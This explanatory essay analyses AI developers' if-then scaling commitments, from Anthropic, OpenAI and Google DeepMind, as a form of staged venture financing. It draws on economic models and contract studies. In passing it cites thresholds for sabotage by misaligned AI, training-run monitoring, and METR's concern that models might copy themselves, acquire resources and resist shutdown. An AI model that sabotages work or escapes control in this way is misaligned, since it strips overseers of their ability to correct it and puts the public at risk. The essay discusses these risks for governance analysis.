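# Conditional Commitments to Pause or Continue AI Scaling, Analysed as Staged Financing

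## What is a milestone-conditioned scaling commitment, and how does it resemble staged financing?

A milestone-conditioned scaling commitment is an AI company's promise to keep scaling only while certain safety conditions hold. Scaling means training and using increasingly capable AI models, mainly through more computing power and better methods. The company names in advance an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon, and the safeguards that such a model would need. If a model reaches that ability before the safeguards are ready, the company pauses or slows its work until they are. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published comparable ones.

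Investors in young technology companies use a similar device. They usually pay for one stage of a project, look at the results, and then decide whether to pay for the next. Economists call this staged financing and have studied it for decades. *The Structure and Governance of Venture-Capital Organizations* (Sahlman, 1990) already described how venture capital firms invest at reasonably well-defined stages. The AI commitments are only about three years old and have no comparable body of theory. The comparison is useful because an economist who reads a venture contract asks who can stop the project and on whose information, and both questions apply to an AI company's promise.

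### The if-then form

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, gives the fullest early explanation of the idea, which Karnofsky had helped to develop the year before. If a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and will delay releasing or developing models if it needs time to implement them. X is the capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire". Y is the safety milestone, the safeguard or body of evidence that the developer must have before it may continue.

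Karnofsky's worked example, on weapons of mass destruction, involves a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that does catastrophic damage. The developer may offer such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. It must also store the model where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), because a thief who had them could run the model without the original restrictions. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it. In practice, this probably means halting development while its models are still some way short of the threshold.

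Nobody can run the real experiment, so developers test models on easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails the easy task would very likely fail the hard one, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. The cautious course is to treat a pass as a warning and bring in the safeguards early.

ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR, developed the design in 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content. It proposes that developers "gate scaling on concrete evaluations and empirical observations", and its argument for doing so is partly political. People who expect catastrophe soon and people who think the worry premature can sign the same conditional promise, because each side expects the tests to prove it right. The argument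 depends on the tests being accurate, as METR acknowledges. The term "if-then" was also in use by then. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) called on the major companies to make detailed "if-then" commitments, and to let independent parties scrutinise them, as an interim measure until regulation was complete.

Anthropic (2023) had already put the idea into practice. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective on 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories handling dangerous germs. Each level pairs a set of abilities with the security and release measures required for models that have them. The company promised to pause scaling, or delay releasing new models, whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to comply with the safety procedures for the corresponding level. It called this pledge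 perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies.

Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (roughly the computing power that the same result would have taken without improvements in training methods), and also every three months. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the level that really worried it. A model that just missed the trigger could grow at most fourfold before the next scheduled test, which is within the sixfold margin, so training could continue between tests without reaching that level if the estimates were right.

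If a test triggered and the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, the company would write new tests and amend the policy. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already gone past that level, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

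*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes if-then commitments as a key part of the frontier safety frameworks that AI companies now publish. Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted until February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

### The investor's version

Genentech, founded in 1976 to make medicines with recombinant DNA, shows staged financing in its simplest form. The founders, among them the biologist Herb Boyer, wanted to raise $3 million, build a facility, hire people and see whether the science worked. Tom Perkins, of the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, wanted to test the science first. His practice, as he recalls in comments collected in SKMurphy's *Something Ventured* (2016), was to "put the risk up front" and get rid of it as fast as possible. He persuaded the founders to contract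 the key experiment out to two existing institutions, which cut the start-up cost to $250,000 because they no longer needed their own laboratory, equipment and staff. If the experiment had failed, the investors would have lost a twelfth of what the original plan required. Success stories like this one are more likely to be told than failures, but the example contains all the elements of staged financing.

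Kleiner Perkins was the principal, the party whose interests (here, whose money) were at stake. The founders were the agent, who acted for the principal and knew more about the work. The $250,000 was a tranche, one instalment of staged funding. The decision that followed the experiment was a gate, the point at which someone stops a project or lets it into its next stage. Because the investors had not promised the rest of the money, they held an abandonment option, the right to stop after an early stage and avoid the later costs. Gilson (2002), in *Engineering a Venture Capital Market*, points out that investors usually have no contractual duty to fund the next round even when the company has met every milestone in its business plan. They negotiate the terms of the new round when it comes due.

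Bergemann and Hege (1997), in *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard and Learning*, put the gate into a small model. A project is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. In each period with funding, a good project succeeds with probability *p*, while a bad one never does. Each period without success should therefore lower everyone's belief α that the project is good, by Bayes' rule:

α(next) = α(1 − *p*) / [α(1 − *p*) + 1 − α]

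If we ignore the founder's incentives, the investor should continue as long as the belief α is at least *c*/*R*, where *R* is the prize for success and *c* is the cost per unit of success probability. Suppose both parties start with a belief of 50 percent, *p* is 0.2 and *R* is three times *c*, so the threshold is one third. Belief falls to 44 percent after one period without success, then to 39, 34 and 29 percent. The investor therefore abandons the project after the fourth failure, when belief first drops below the threshold.

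Suppose the founder secretly spends the first tranche on herself. She knows that no real attempt took place, so her belief in the project stays at 50 percent. The investor thinks the money went into research, so the lack of success lowers the investor's belief to 44 percent. This is moral hazard, the agent's incentive to act or report in its own interest when the principal cannot see what it does. By controlling how the money is spent, the founder in this model also controls the information the investor uses to decide.

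### Setting the two side by side

The table uses Anthropic's policy of 2023 for the AI column, since it is the original and spells out most of the roles.

| | Staged financing | Scaling commitment |
|---|---|---|
| What the gate releases | A tranche of money, enough to reach the next milestone | Permission to train or release a more capable model |
| Who decides | The investor | The company's own management and board |
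| Who reports | The founders, to an investor who often sits on their board | The company's own testers and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of its governing bodies |
| What counts as a milestone | A result that removes a risk, such as a working prototype | Safeguards that are ready before a model crosses a capability threshold |
| What stopping means | No further money; often the end of the firm or new management | A pause in training until the safeguards are ready; customers keep the models they have |

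Some cells in the table simplify actual practice. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003), a study of venture contracts, found that investors allocate cash flow, board, voting and liquidation rights separately, and often make them depend on later events. Investors can also continue on tougher terms instead of stopping. In *That Thing Venture Capitalists Do*, Berlin (1998) uses a fictional biotech start-up to show that when a founder misses a target, an investor who continues demands a larger share of the firm for the next instalment. The 2023 policy set no comparable penalty for a late safeguard. The company would lose time, and it committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

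The two gates also have opposite defaults. A start-up runs out of money unless its investors are convinced to keep funding it, whereas an AI company keeps training unless someone produces a warning sign. Weak or ambiguous evidence therefore tends to produce false stops in venture finance, where a project ends that should have continued, and false passes in AI, where one continues that should have stopped. Any analysis of a scaling commitment has to consider what happens when a test is inconclusive. Such cases will be common because testers can probably never fully rule out a dangerous ability, as Karnofsky concedes in the Carnegie Endowment paper, whereas a prototype either works or does not. The two parties also have different reasons to shade their reports, since a founder gains by announcing a milestone and an AI developer gains by finding that its model is still below the threshold.

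### Where the comparison strains

An investor who funds a bad project loses only the investment. The catastrophes Anthropic had in mind would cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and nearly all of that harm would fall on people who own no part of the company. The principal in the AI case is largely the public, which negotiated no terms and has no abandonment option.

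This changes where the gate should sit. Suppose, for illustration, that the next model would earn its developer $10 billion, and that a catastrophe would cost $500 billion in total, of which the developer would lose at most $50 billion, its whole value. A developer that counts only its own gains and losses will go ahead at any risk of catastrophe below 20 percent (10/50). If everyone's losses are counted, the limit falls to 2 percent. If customers also gain $10 billion from the model, the limit rises to 4 percent, which is still a fifth of the developer's own limit. Evidence that investors choose their stopping points well shows that those choices serve the investors' interests. It does not carry over to a case in which others bear most of the loss, unless something such as liability or regulation makes the company bear it.

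Venture investors can also fail and try again. Berlin reports that more than a third of venture investments have lost money and nearly 12 percent lost everything, and large pension funds still find the business attractive, because a few winners pay for the rest. That reasoning breaks down when one loss could end the series. If each of ten successive gates lets through a 2 percent chance of an unrecoverable disaster, the chance of at least one is about 18 percent, and no later success makes up for it. False passes then weigh far more than false stops, and average returns are the wrong measure. (How much more depends on what a pause costs, and that is a real cost: a model able to help with weapons may also help with medical research.)

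Timing also matters, because an abandonment option protects its holder only from harm that would come after the gate. If Perkins's experiment failed, only $250,000 would be lost. With AI, the step that yields the information may be the dangerous one, because developers learn most about a model's abilities by training it, and a sufficiently capable model is a risk from the moment it exists, if only because someone could steal it. METR raises the possibility of models that can copy themselves and acquire resources, and that might be impractical to shut down once loose. Anthropic's sixfold margin was an attempt to get the information before the danger arose. The distance between an AI gate's trigger and the harm therefore matters as much as the rule for what happens at the trigger.

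Finally, the company often controls both the money and the decision to continue. Start-up founders need investors to release the next tranche, whereas an AI developer with revenue or capital in hand can train a model, test it, interpret the results and decide for itself whether to go on. It can also change the rules. Under the 2023 policy, an amendment needed the approval of Anthropic's board after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and nobody outside the company had a veto. Renegotiation is common in venture finance too, but there the investor can refuse new terms by withholding the money. The company is also an agent for both its shareholders, who mostly gain from continuing, and the public, which bears much of the risk but has no contract with the company. Analysts should therefore treat the abandonment option as uncertain and look for whatever would make the company use it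 against its own commercial interest, such as law, outside auditors, its reputation or its staff. Karnofsky wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that voluntary commitments should not be expected, in the long run, to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

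## What conditions do safety policies and investors impose on AI companies today?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy that ties their work to conditions. Like a contract, each policy has a trigger for obligations, someone who establishes whether the trigger has occurred, someone who decides how to respond, and someone who may change the wording. The policies are not legal contracts, since the public signed nothing and gave nothing in return. The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026; version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI was still applying in September 2026; and version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025.

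| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four capability thresholds: known chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment |
| What the company must do | Keep up existing protections, carry out its own safety projects, publish regular Risk Reports | At High, have adequate safeguards before release; at Critical, have them during development too | Complete a safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) before release |
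| Who measures | Mainly its own experts | Mainly its own staff, who report to an internal Safety Advisory Group | Mainly its own staff |
| Who decides | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The CEO or someone the CEO designates; the board may reverse the decision | Internal governance bodies |
| Who amends the text | The board, on a proposal from the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The CEO or designate, on the Group's recommendation | Google |
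| Is there still a promise to pause? | In two situations, both of which depend on competitors | Yes, at Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Release waits for the safety case |

### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

For each of its four thresholds, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It states that it cannot commit to following the second list on its own.

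Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans differ most on the more dangerous abilities, such as helping to build novel weapons. A model crosses the novel-weapons threshold when a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, and so build a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that neither using the product nor stealing the weights would make even a team like that significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It thinks this would probably take security at about the fourth of the five levels that the research institute RAND has defined for protecting model weights. Anthropic itself plans only to extend the protections it already uses against simpler weapons to more kinds of use, work out the most worrying routes to an attack, and share them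 with policymakers. It could do all of that and still fall short of its own recommendation. Anthropic says it expects to meet the recommended standard for simpler weapons and for sabotage, but it states no such expectation for novel weapons.

The automated-research threshold has the widest effects because a model that crosses it counts as "highly capable", which triggers other clauses, including one on external review. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace Anthropic's whole research and engineering staff at a cost within a factor of five, or if the speed of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly caused much of the increase. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of progress at the old pace in one year, so if effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, the doubled rate is 81-fold.

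The old pace includes the fastest sustained progress from before AI contributed much to the research. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, and the tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have then doubled the rate, because two years at threefold make ninefold, but the overall trend has not changed and the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic made this explicit in July 2026. It argues that a steady trend may continue, whereas the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement. It also concedes that the threshold has been hard to define precisely.

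Once a model has crossed a threshold, Anthropic's own plan is mostly a list of tasks. The company will run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development activity, use AI systems to search the logs for problems, and assess the model's alignment systematically. It will also build an internal team that is better at finding ways round its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. An outsider with access could check most of this work, but completing it would not show that the model is safe. Anthropic also describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets against which it will grade itself, rather than hard commitments.

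The firmest obligations concern information. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it finds that a model in internal use poses much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report, staff can report breaches anonymously, and an outside party checks about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. Unlike a venture investor, a reader of the Risk Report who thinks the risk is too high cannot refuse the next round of funding, although having 200 well-informed employees probably constrains the company somewhat.

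Anthropic's CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the claim that rivals' models make the added risk small. Anthropic still firmly promises to delay if it has a clear lead or if its competitors can all show strong safety measures. In other cases, it "would strongly consider" pausing. In April 2026, it clarified that it can pause whenever it thinks fit, as any company can, but this adds no obligation to pause.

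The text is also easy to change. The board still only has to consult the Trust, and Anthropic can publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect. The company issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Not all of the changes loosened the terms. The April revisions, for example, gave the Trust the power to request an external review.

### OpenAI's halt clause

OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It rates a model Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI's policy contains the plainest promise to pause of the three policies. For each of its three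 areas, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

The clause's weak point is its condition for resuming, because OpenAI had not specified the required safeguards when it wrote the clause. Nobody outside the company could therefore say what would end a halt. In staged financing, the equivalent would be letting a start-up founder set the milestone on the day the money was due. The framework separately requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so a written standard alone should not be enough, but OpenAI also judges whether that requirement is met.

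OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. But it announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, only after concluding that its upcoming Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating under the existing framework.

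Some new terms took effect before the rewrite was complete. OpenAI now requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as its Sol model. The monitoring samples every token, the small units of text a model processes, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. According to Constantin, this uses roughly 20 percent more computing power. That matters if these policies are read as contracts, because a company can avoid the extra computing by deciding that a model falls just below the threshold.

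OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes a condition closer to an investor's gate. Developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would reverse the usual default, since training would stop until someone had made the case for continuing. The effect would depend on the standard the documentation had to meet. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was then still working on a framework to codify the practice. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before each move to the next stage.

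The CEO of OpenAI, or the CEO's designate, decides whether the company has met its conditions. Staff test a model and report to the Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation to that person. The same person appoints the Group's members for one-year terms and may decide without them, and OpenAI states that the Group cannot "filibuster". Changes to the framework go through the same process. The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, but the board has to choose to use these powers. Outsiders cannot be sure who does the testing. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team still exists.

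Two companies could also reach different findings from the same events. OpenAI rates a model Critical for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it cuts the time needed for a generation's worth of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is a twofold speed-up. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The baselines differ, so the comparison is rough, but a speed-up of that size is close to Anthropic's threshold and probably well short of OpenAI's fivefold one.

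### Conditions on release, and what the law adds

Google DeepMind imposes its main safety condition at release. It runs early-warning tests meant to warn the company before a model reaches a critical capability level. Once a model reaches that level, the company reviews a safety case before releasing it to the public. It also reviews a safety case before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. These conditions apply only after a model has been built.

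OpenAI makes a similar promise in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. If a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy it until further safeguards bring the risk down. The document covers much smaller disasters than the *Preparedness Framework*, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also deals with inconclusive tests, which the voluntary policies leave mostly to judgement. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Investors in staged financing are similarly cautious, and generally withhold payment unless there is evidence that a milestone has been met.

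A California law requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is very little for companies of this size, though a public finding of violation might hurt more than the fine. The law also doesn't cover everything in the companies' safety policies. OpenAI has designated its governance document as its framework under the law, but its halt clause is in a different document. Anthropic likewise handles its legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI can also change its designated framework, presenting material changes to two of its boards for oversight and publishing them with its reasons within 30 days.

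The companies ask governments for stricter conditions than they commit to themselves. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for rules that would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Anthropic made a similar pledge in 2023 but no longer makes it unilaterally. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports "pacing the frontier" through collective action by developers and government intervention, with concrete proposals to follow. A company can consistently want a rule for everyone while declining to follow it alone. But these are recommendations, so a company would not break a promise by ignoring its own.

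### What investors ask for

Investors also attach conditions to the money they give AI companies, and they have released some of the largest sums in tranches. In 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with $10 billion up front. The total could have fallen to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured as a more conventional for-profit company by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, and SoftBank paid the rest of its share in December.

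In September 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt of data-centre capacity came into use. The plan did not go ahead in that form, and in February 2026 Nvidia agreed to put $30 billion into a larger funding round. Amazon pledged $50 billion in the same round, $15 billion at first and the other $35 billion once certain conditions were met.

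None of the conditions that SoftBank and Nvidia announced concerned safety, so those terms would not have let either investor withhold money from OpenAI over a missed safety milestone. Their private agreements may contain other conditions. Nvidia's original plan would have discouraged a pause because it tied payments to scaling, so a pause in building would have delayed the next instalment. Nvidia also had another reason to want the data centres built, since it sells the chips that go into them.

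A made-up example illustrates the size of this pressure. Suppose a company will receive $20 billion if it meets a commercial deadline, and a six-week safety pause would raise its chance of missing the deadline from 5 percent to 25 percent. The pause would then cost the company $4 billion in expected funding, plus any lost sales. A second $20 billion tranche, paid only if the company met a safety milestone, would offset the lost funding if skipping the pause raised the chance of missing that milestone by 20 percentage points. Investors could in principle add such a term, but they have little reason to while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

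Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering, the largest on record, with no tranches. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Unlike Genentech's backers, Anthropic's new shareholders can leave only by selling their shares, which takes no money out of the company. The cash may make a pause easier to afford, since Anthropic does not depend on a next instalment. But shareholders cannot demand a pause by withholding money they have already paid.

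Investors can still push the share price down, which would matter to a company that pays staff in shares or wants to raise more money. The one small test so far came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks, and by longer if the company was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Ortutay reported that the shares rose 15.9 percent that day, to $106.45. The rise suggests that investors will tolerate a short delay when the company chooses the timing, but it does not prove that they welcomed this one, because Amodei's essay on regulation came out with the announcement and other news may have moved the price.

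## Why do investors release money in stages, and does it work?

Take a project that costs 20 now and 80 later, and has a 30 percent chance of paying 250 at the end (in millions of dollars, say). An investor who commits all 100 at the start can expect to get back 0.3 × 250 = 75, and so to lose 25. Now suppose the first 20 pays for a test that reveals for certain whether the project will succeed, and the investor drops it if the answer is no. The investor always spends the 20, but spends the 80 only in the 30 percent of cases where the 250 will follow:

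−20 + 0.3 × (250 − 80) = +31

The whole gain of 56 comes from the 80 that the investor keeps in the 70 percent of cases where the project would have failed (0.7 × 80). The project's chance of success and its payoff are unchanged. An investor who paid the 80 regardless of the test result would be back at an expected value of −25.

### What the right to stop is worth

Few tests are that good. If the gate lets through a fraction *a* of the failures (false passes) and stops a fraction *b* of the successes (false stops), the project is worth

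31 − 56*a* − 51*b*

where 51 is what the investor would forgo by stopping every success (0.3 × 170). With no false stops, a test that lets through half of the failures still leaves the project worth 3. One that lets through 60 percent turns it into a losing investment again.

Staging helps less when most of the money has to be spent before the test. If the same project cost 80 before the test and 20 after it, its expected value with staging would be −80 + 0.3 × (250 − 20) = −11. Tom Perkins avoided this problem at Genentech by paying for the key experiment before the laboratory. In their 2012 paper *Staged Investments in Entrepreneurial Financing*, Sandeep Dahiya and Korok Ray concluded more generally that it is efficient to invest more in later rounds, because early results let investors drop the weaker ventures. Rounds that grow over time would fit this argument, but they are not enough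 to show that investors are sorting good ventures from bad, because a company with more staff and customers needs more money anyway.

A gate is also worth more when the outcome is very uncertain. If the project had a 90 percent chance of success, it would be worth 125 with all the money up front and 133 with the money in stages. The gate would add only 8, and an investor who expected the test to cause delays costing more than that would be better off without the gate.

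Releasing money in stages works only if the right person decides whether to continue. A founder who has put in no money of her own and will own part of the company gains from continuing at almost any chance of success. Fluck, Garrison and Myers (2005) therefore argue in *Venture Capital Contracting and Syndication* that the investor is better placed to decide when to stop. The founder may also hide bad news. In *Start-up Financing, Entry and Innovation*, Parry (2025) models investors who pay in instalments for this reason. A founder who hides a failure with 80 in the bank can waste all of it, but one who receives 20 at a time can waste only 20 before the next review.

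### Protecting money already spent

Staging also protects an investor from the founder's bargaining power. *Staged Financing* (Neher, 1999) considers a founder who cannot credibly promise not to renegotiate once she has the money. She knows the technology, and the company may be worth little without her, so after the investor has paid, she can threaten to leave unless the investor accepts a smaller claim. Economists call this hold-up. An investor who expects it may refuse to pay up front, even for a project that would leave both sides better off.

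Instalments help because the early ones create collateral for the later ones. Suppose a project costs 100 and is certain to pay 150 if the founder stays. She can threaten to leave only once, just after the last payment, and without her, newly bought equipment would sell for half its cost. If the investor paid all 100 on the first day, it could recover only 50 by selling the equipment. She could therefore push its claim down to about 50, so it would not invest.

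Suppose instead that the investor pays 40 at first, and pays the remaining 60 only once the founder has built a working prototype that another team would buy for 70. When she makes her threat, the investor can fall back on the prototype, worth 70, and half the value of the new equipment, worth 30. The investor gets its 100 back, and the project goes ahead.

The protection is incomplete. *Staged Financing with a Variable Return* (Smirnov and Wait, 2007) places no restriction on how the collateral grows and still finds that some profitable projects may not proceed, even if the founder has her own money or neither side minds waiting. Still, the investor has some bargaining power as long as it has money left to pay.

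### What staging costs

An investor who can refuse the next instalment can also exploit the founder. Fluck and colleagues built a numerical model that measures this cost on the same scale as the benefit of stopping. A start-up needs two investments that add up to 100, and its final value is

*P* = *f*₀ × *f*₁ × *V*

*V* is the company's potential value, which has an expected level of 150 at the start and then moves at random. The founder's effort determines *f*₀ and *f*₁, the fractions of that potential that the company achieves in the first and second stages. More effort brings each fraction closer to 1, with diminishing returns, but the founder alone bears the burden of that effort. After the first stage, both sides see how *V* has moved before the decision to continue or stop.

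In one version, a single investor pays for both stages and sets the terms of the second when it comes due. The founder expects the investor to take most of the gains then, so she works less from the start. With two equal investments and moderate uncertainty, her early effort is about half of what she would choose if she owned the whole company, and the first stage achieves about 88 percent of its potential instead of 99 percent. In another version, the investor provides all 100 at the start, permanently fixes both parties' shares, and lets the founder decide whether to continue. The table shows the project's total expected value, minus the investments and the cost of the founder's effort.

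| Split of the 100, and uncertainty | One investor, two stages | One investor, all up front | Two stages, with competing investors pricing the second | Founder pays for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 then 50, moderate | 17.01 | 26.89 | 27.55 | 37.90 |
| 50 then 50, high | 22.05 | 27.53 | 30.95 | 41.48 |
| 10 then 90, moderate | 26.71 | 26.89 | 31.49 | 40.98 |
| 10 then 90, high | 38.87 | 27.53 | 45.55 | 54.44 |

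With a single investor, paying up front is better than staging in three of the four rows, though only narrowly in the third. Staging is clearly better in the last row, where the investor can hold back 90 percent of the money and the company's value is very uncertain, so the right to stop is worth most. In the first row, even the investor does better by giving up that right, with an expected profit of 19.36 when it pays everything up front and 13.58 when it pays in two stages.

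The first row gives the potential value below which the project stops after the first stage. A founder who owned everything would continue above about 55. A founder who already has all of the investor's money continues above about 24, although finishing the project costs 50, so paying up front produces false passes. A single investor who controls the second payment refuses to continue below about 71, which produces false stops.

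In the model, the first investor can remedy this problem by committing at the start to let competing investors set the terms of the second round. The founder then expects better treatment and works harder, because the newcomers have no existing stake to enlarge at her expense. This arrangement produced more value than either of the others in every case Fluck and colleagues tried, and the first investor also earned more, despite ending up with a smaller share of the company.

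These results come from chosen inputs, not measurements of real companies, and the single-investor case is probably too harsh. In that case the founder's share shrinks as the company gains value, whereas in real venture contracts it tends to grow. Fluck and colleagues take this as a sign that real second rounds are reasonably competitive, and use the single-investor case as a benchmark without arguing that it is realistic.

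Waiting for information can reduce the investor's share of a business. Tennert, Lambert and Burghof (2018), in *Moral Hazard in High-Risk Environments*, model an investor who can expand a business at once or wait to see whether the market collapses. A skilled founder gives up other work during the wait and demands a larger share for staying, so the investor should not wait to learn everything they could. The researchers tested the idea on 3,639 European financing events, tracking whether the stock market had become more volatile in the year before the follow-on investment, and they report finding the same trade-off in the data.

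A company can also fail at a gate, whatever its progress, because investors have stopped funding anyone. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Financing Risk and Innovation*, show that investors who fear this put in more money up front. That protects the company, but the investors give up part of their right to stop. This hurts the most innovative ventures most, because the right to stop is most valuable when funding them. According to Parry, the venture firm Sequoia advised its companies in 2008 to "raise as much as possible".

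### What investors write into their contracts

If staging exists to catch hidden trouble, investors should check more often where trouble is easier to hide. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) examined a random sample of 794 venture-backed firms and found that investors did monitor more often in industries with fewer tangible assets, more research spending, and higher market values relative to book value (a sign that most of a company's worth lies in future growth). This makes sense because an outsider can inspect and sell a half-finished factory more easily than a half-finished drug.

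Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) studied 213 financing rounds in 119 companies backed by 14 venture firms and found that none of the measures Gompers used had a significant effect on the timing of rounds. They suggest that their smaller sample may partly explain the difference, so their finding is only weak evidence against Gompers's result.

Other researchers often cite the study's finding that about 73 percent of rounds contained some kind of contingency, meaning any term that depends on a later event. The most common such event was the founder staying with the company, in 40.8 percent of rounds. Founders who left typically lost shares that they had not yet earned. The 73 percent figure therefore does not show that later instalments generally depend on the company reaching its milestones. *Convertibles and Milestones in Staged Financing* (Wang and Wang, 2007) is one paper that cites it as evidence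 for that claim.

Only 14.6 percent of rounds attached any condition to the release of money that investors had already committed. Among companies' first rounds, the figure was 20.4 percent. Investors in the sample typically committed $4.5 million and paid $3.6 million of it on the day the deal closed, although in two rounds they paid only 5 percent up front.

These conditions concerned actions somewhat more often than results. In 8.9 percent of rounds, investors released money once the company had taken an action, such as hiring a chief executive or completing a new business plan. In 4.2 percent they required financial results, and in 3.3 percent other results, such as finished clinical tests or an approved patent. A contract could contain more than one kind of condition. Investors may have chosen actions more often because they are easier to verify, though actions prove less than results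 do, as with Anthropic's list of safety projects.

Written milestones control only a small part of the money in venture finance. Most staging happens between rounds. A company spends all of a small round and must then ask for more money, which, as Gilson pointed out, investors usually have no duty to provide. *Multilateral Contracting in Stage Financing* (Fulghieri, Hu and Varas, 2025) offers a theory of when each method is better. Separate rounds with different investors should work better when there is little informed capital, which is money from investors who can screen and monitor a company themselves. Otherwise, a single investor who pays by milestone may do better.

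Kaplan and Stromberg found that investors were more likely to tie committed money to milestones in ventures where they also held a majority of votes and board seats. In 18 percent of rounds, the contract would give them control of the board if the company did badly. Milestones are therefore one of several tools these investors have, and they can often replace the management as well.

The 14 venture firms all had a relationship with the researchers, the financing rounds date from 1986 to 1999, and the sample includes only 59 percent of the rounds completed by the companies they funded. The study is good evidence of what experienced American investors wrote into contracts in the 1990s. It did not try to measure performance, so it cannot show whether the terms improved the companies' chances.

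### Do staged ventures do better?

Comparing ventures that had many funding rounds with ventures that had few would not show whether staging works. A company has to survive one round to reach the next, so successful companies would have more rounds even if staging had no effect. There is also a bias in the other direction, because Gompers found that investors check riskier companies more often. Frequent checks could therefore look harmful when they were only a response to risk.

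In *The Causes and Consequences of Venture Capital Stage Financing* (2011), Xuan Tian partly got round this by comparing investors at different distances from the companies they fund. Distant investors, who cannot easily visit, used more rounds, with shorter gaps between them, and paid less in each. Staging was associated with a higher chance of a stock market listing, and with better performance and survival around and after the listing, but only when the investor was far away. Nearby investors seem to learn what they need by watching the company directly, so staging adds little.

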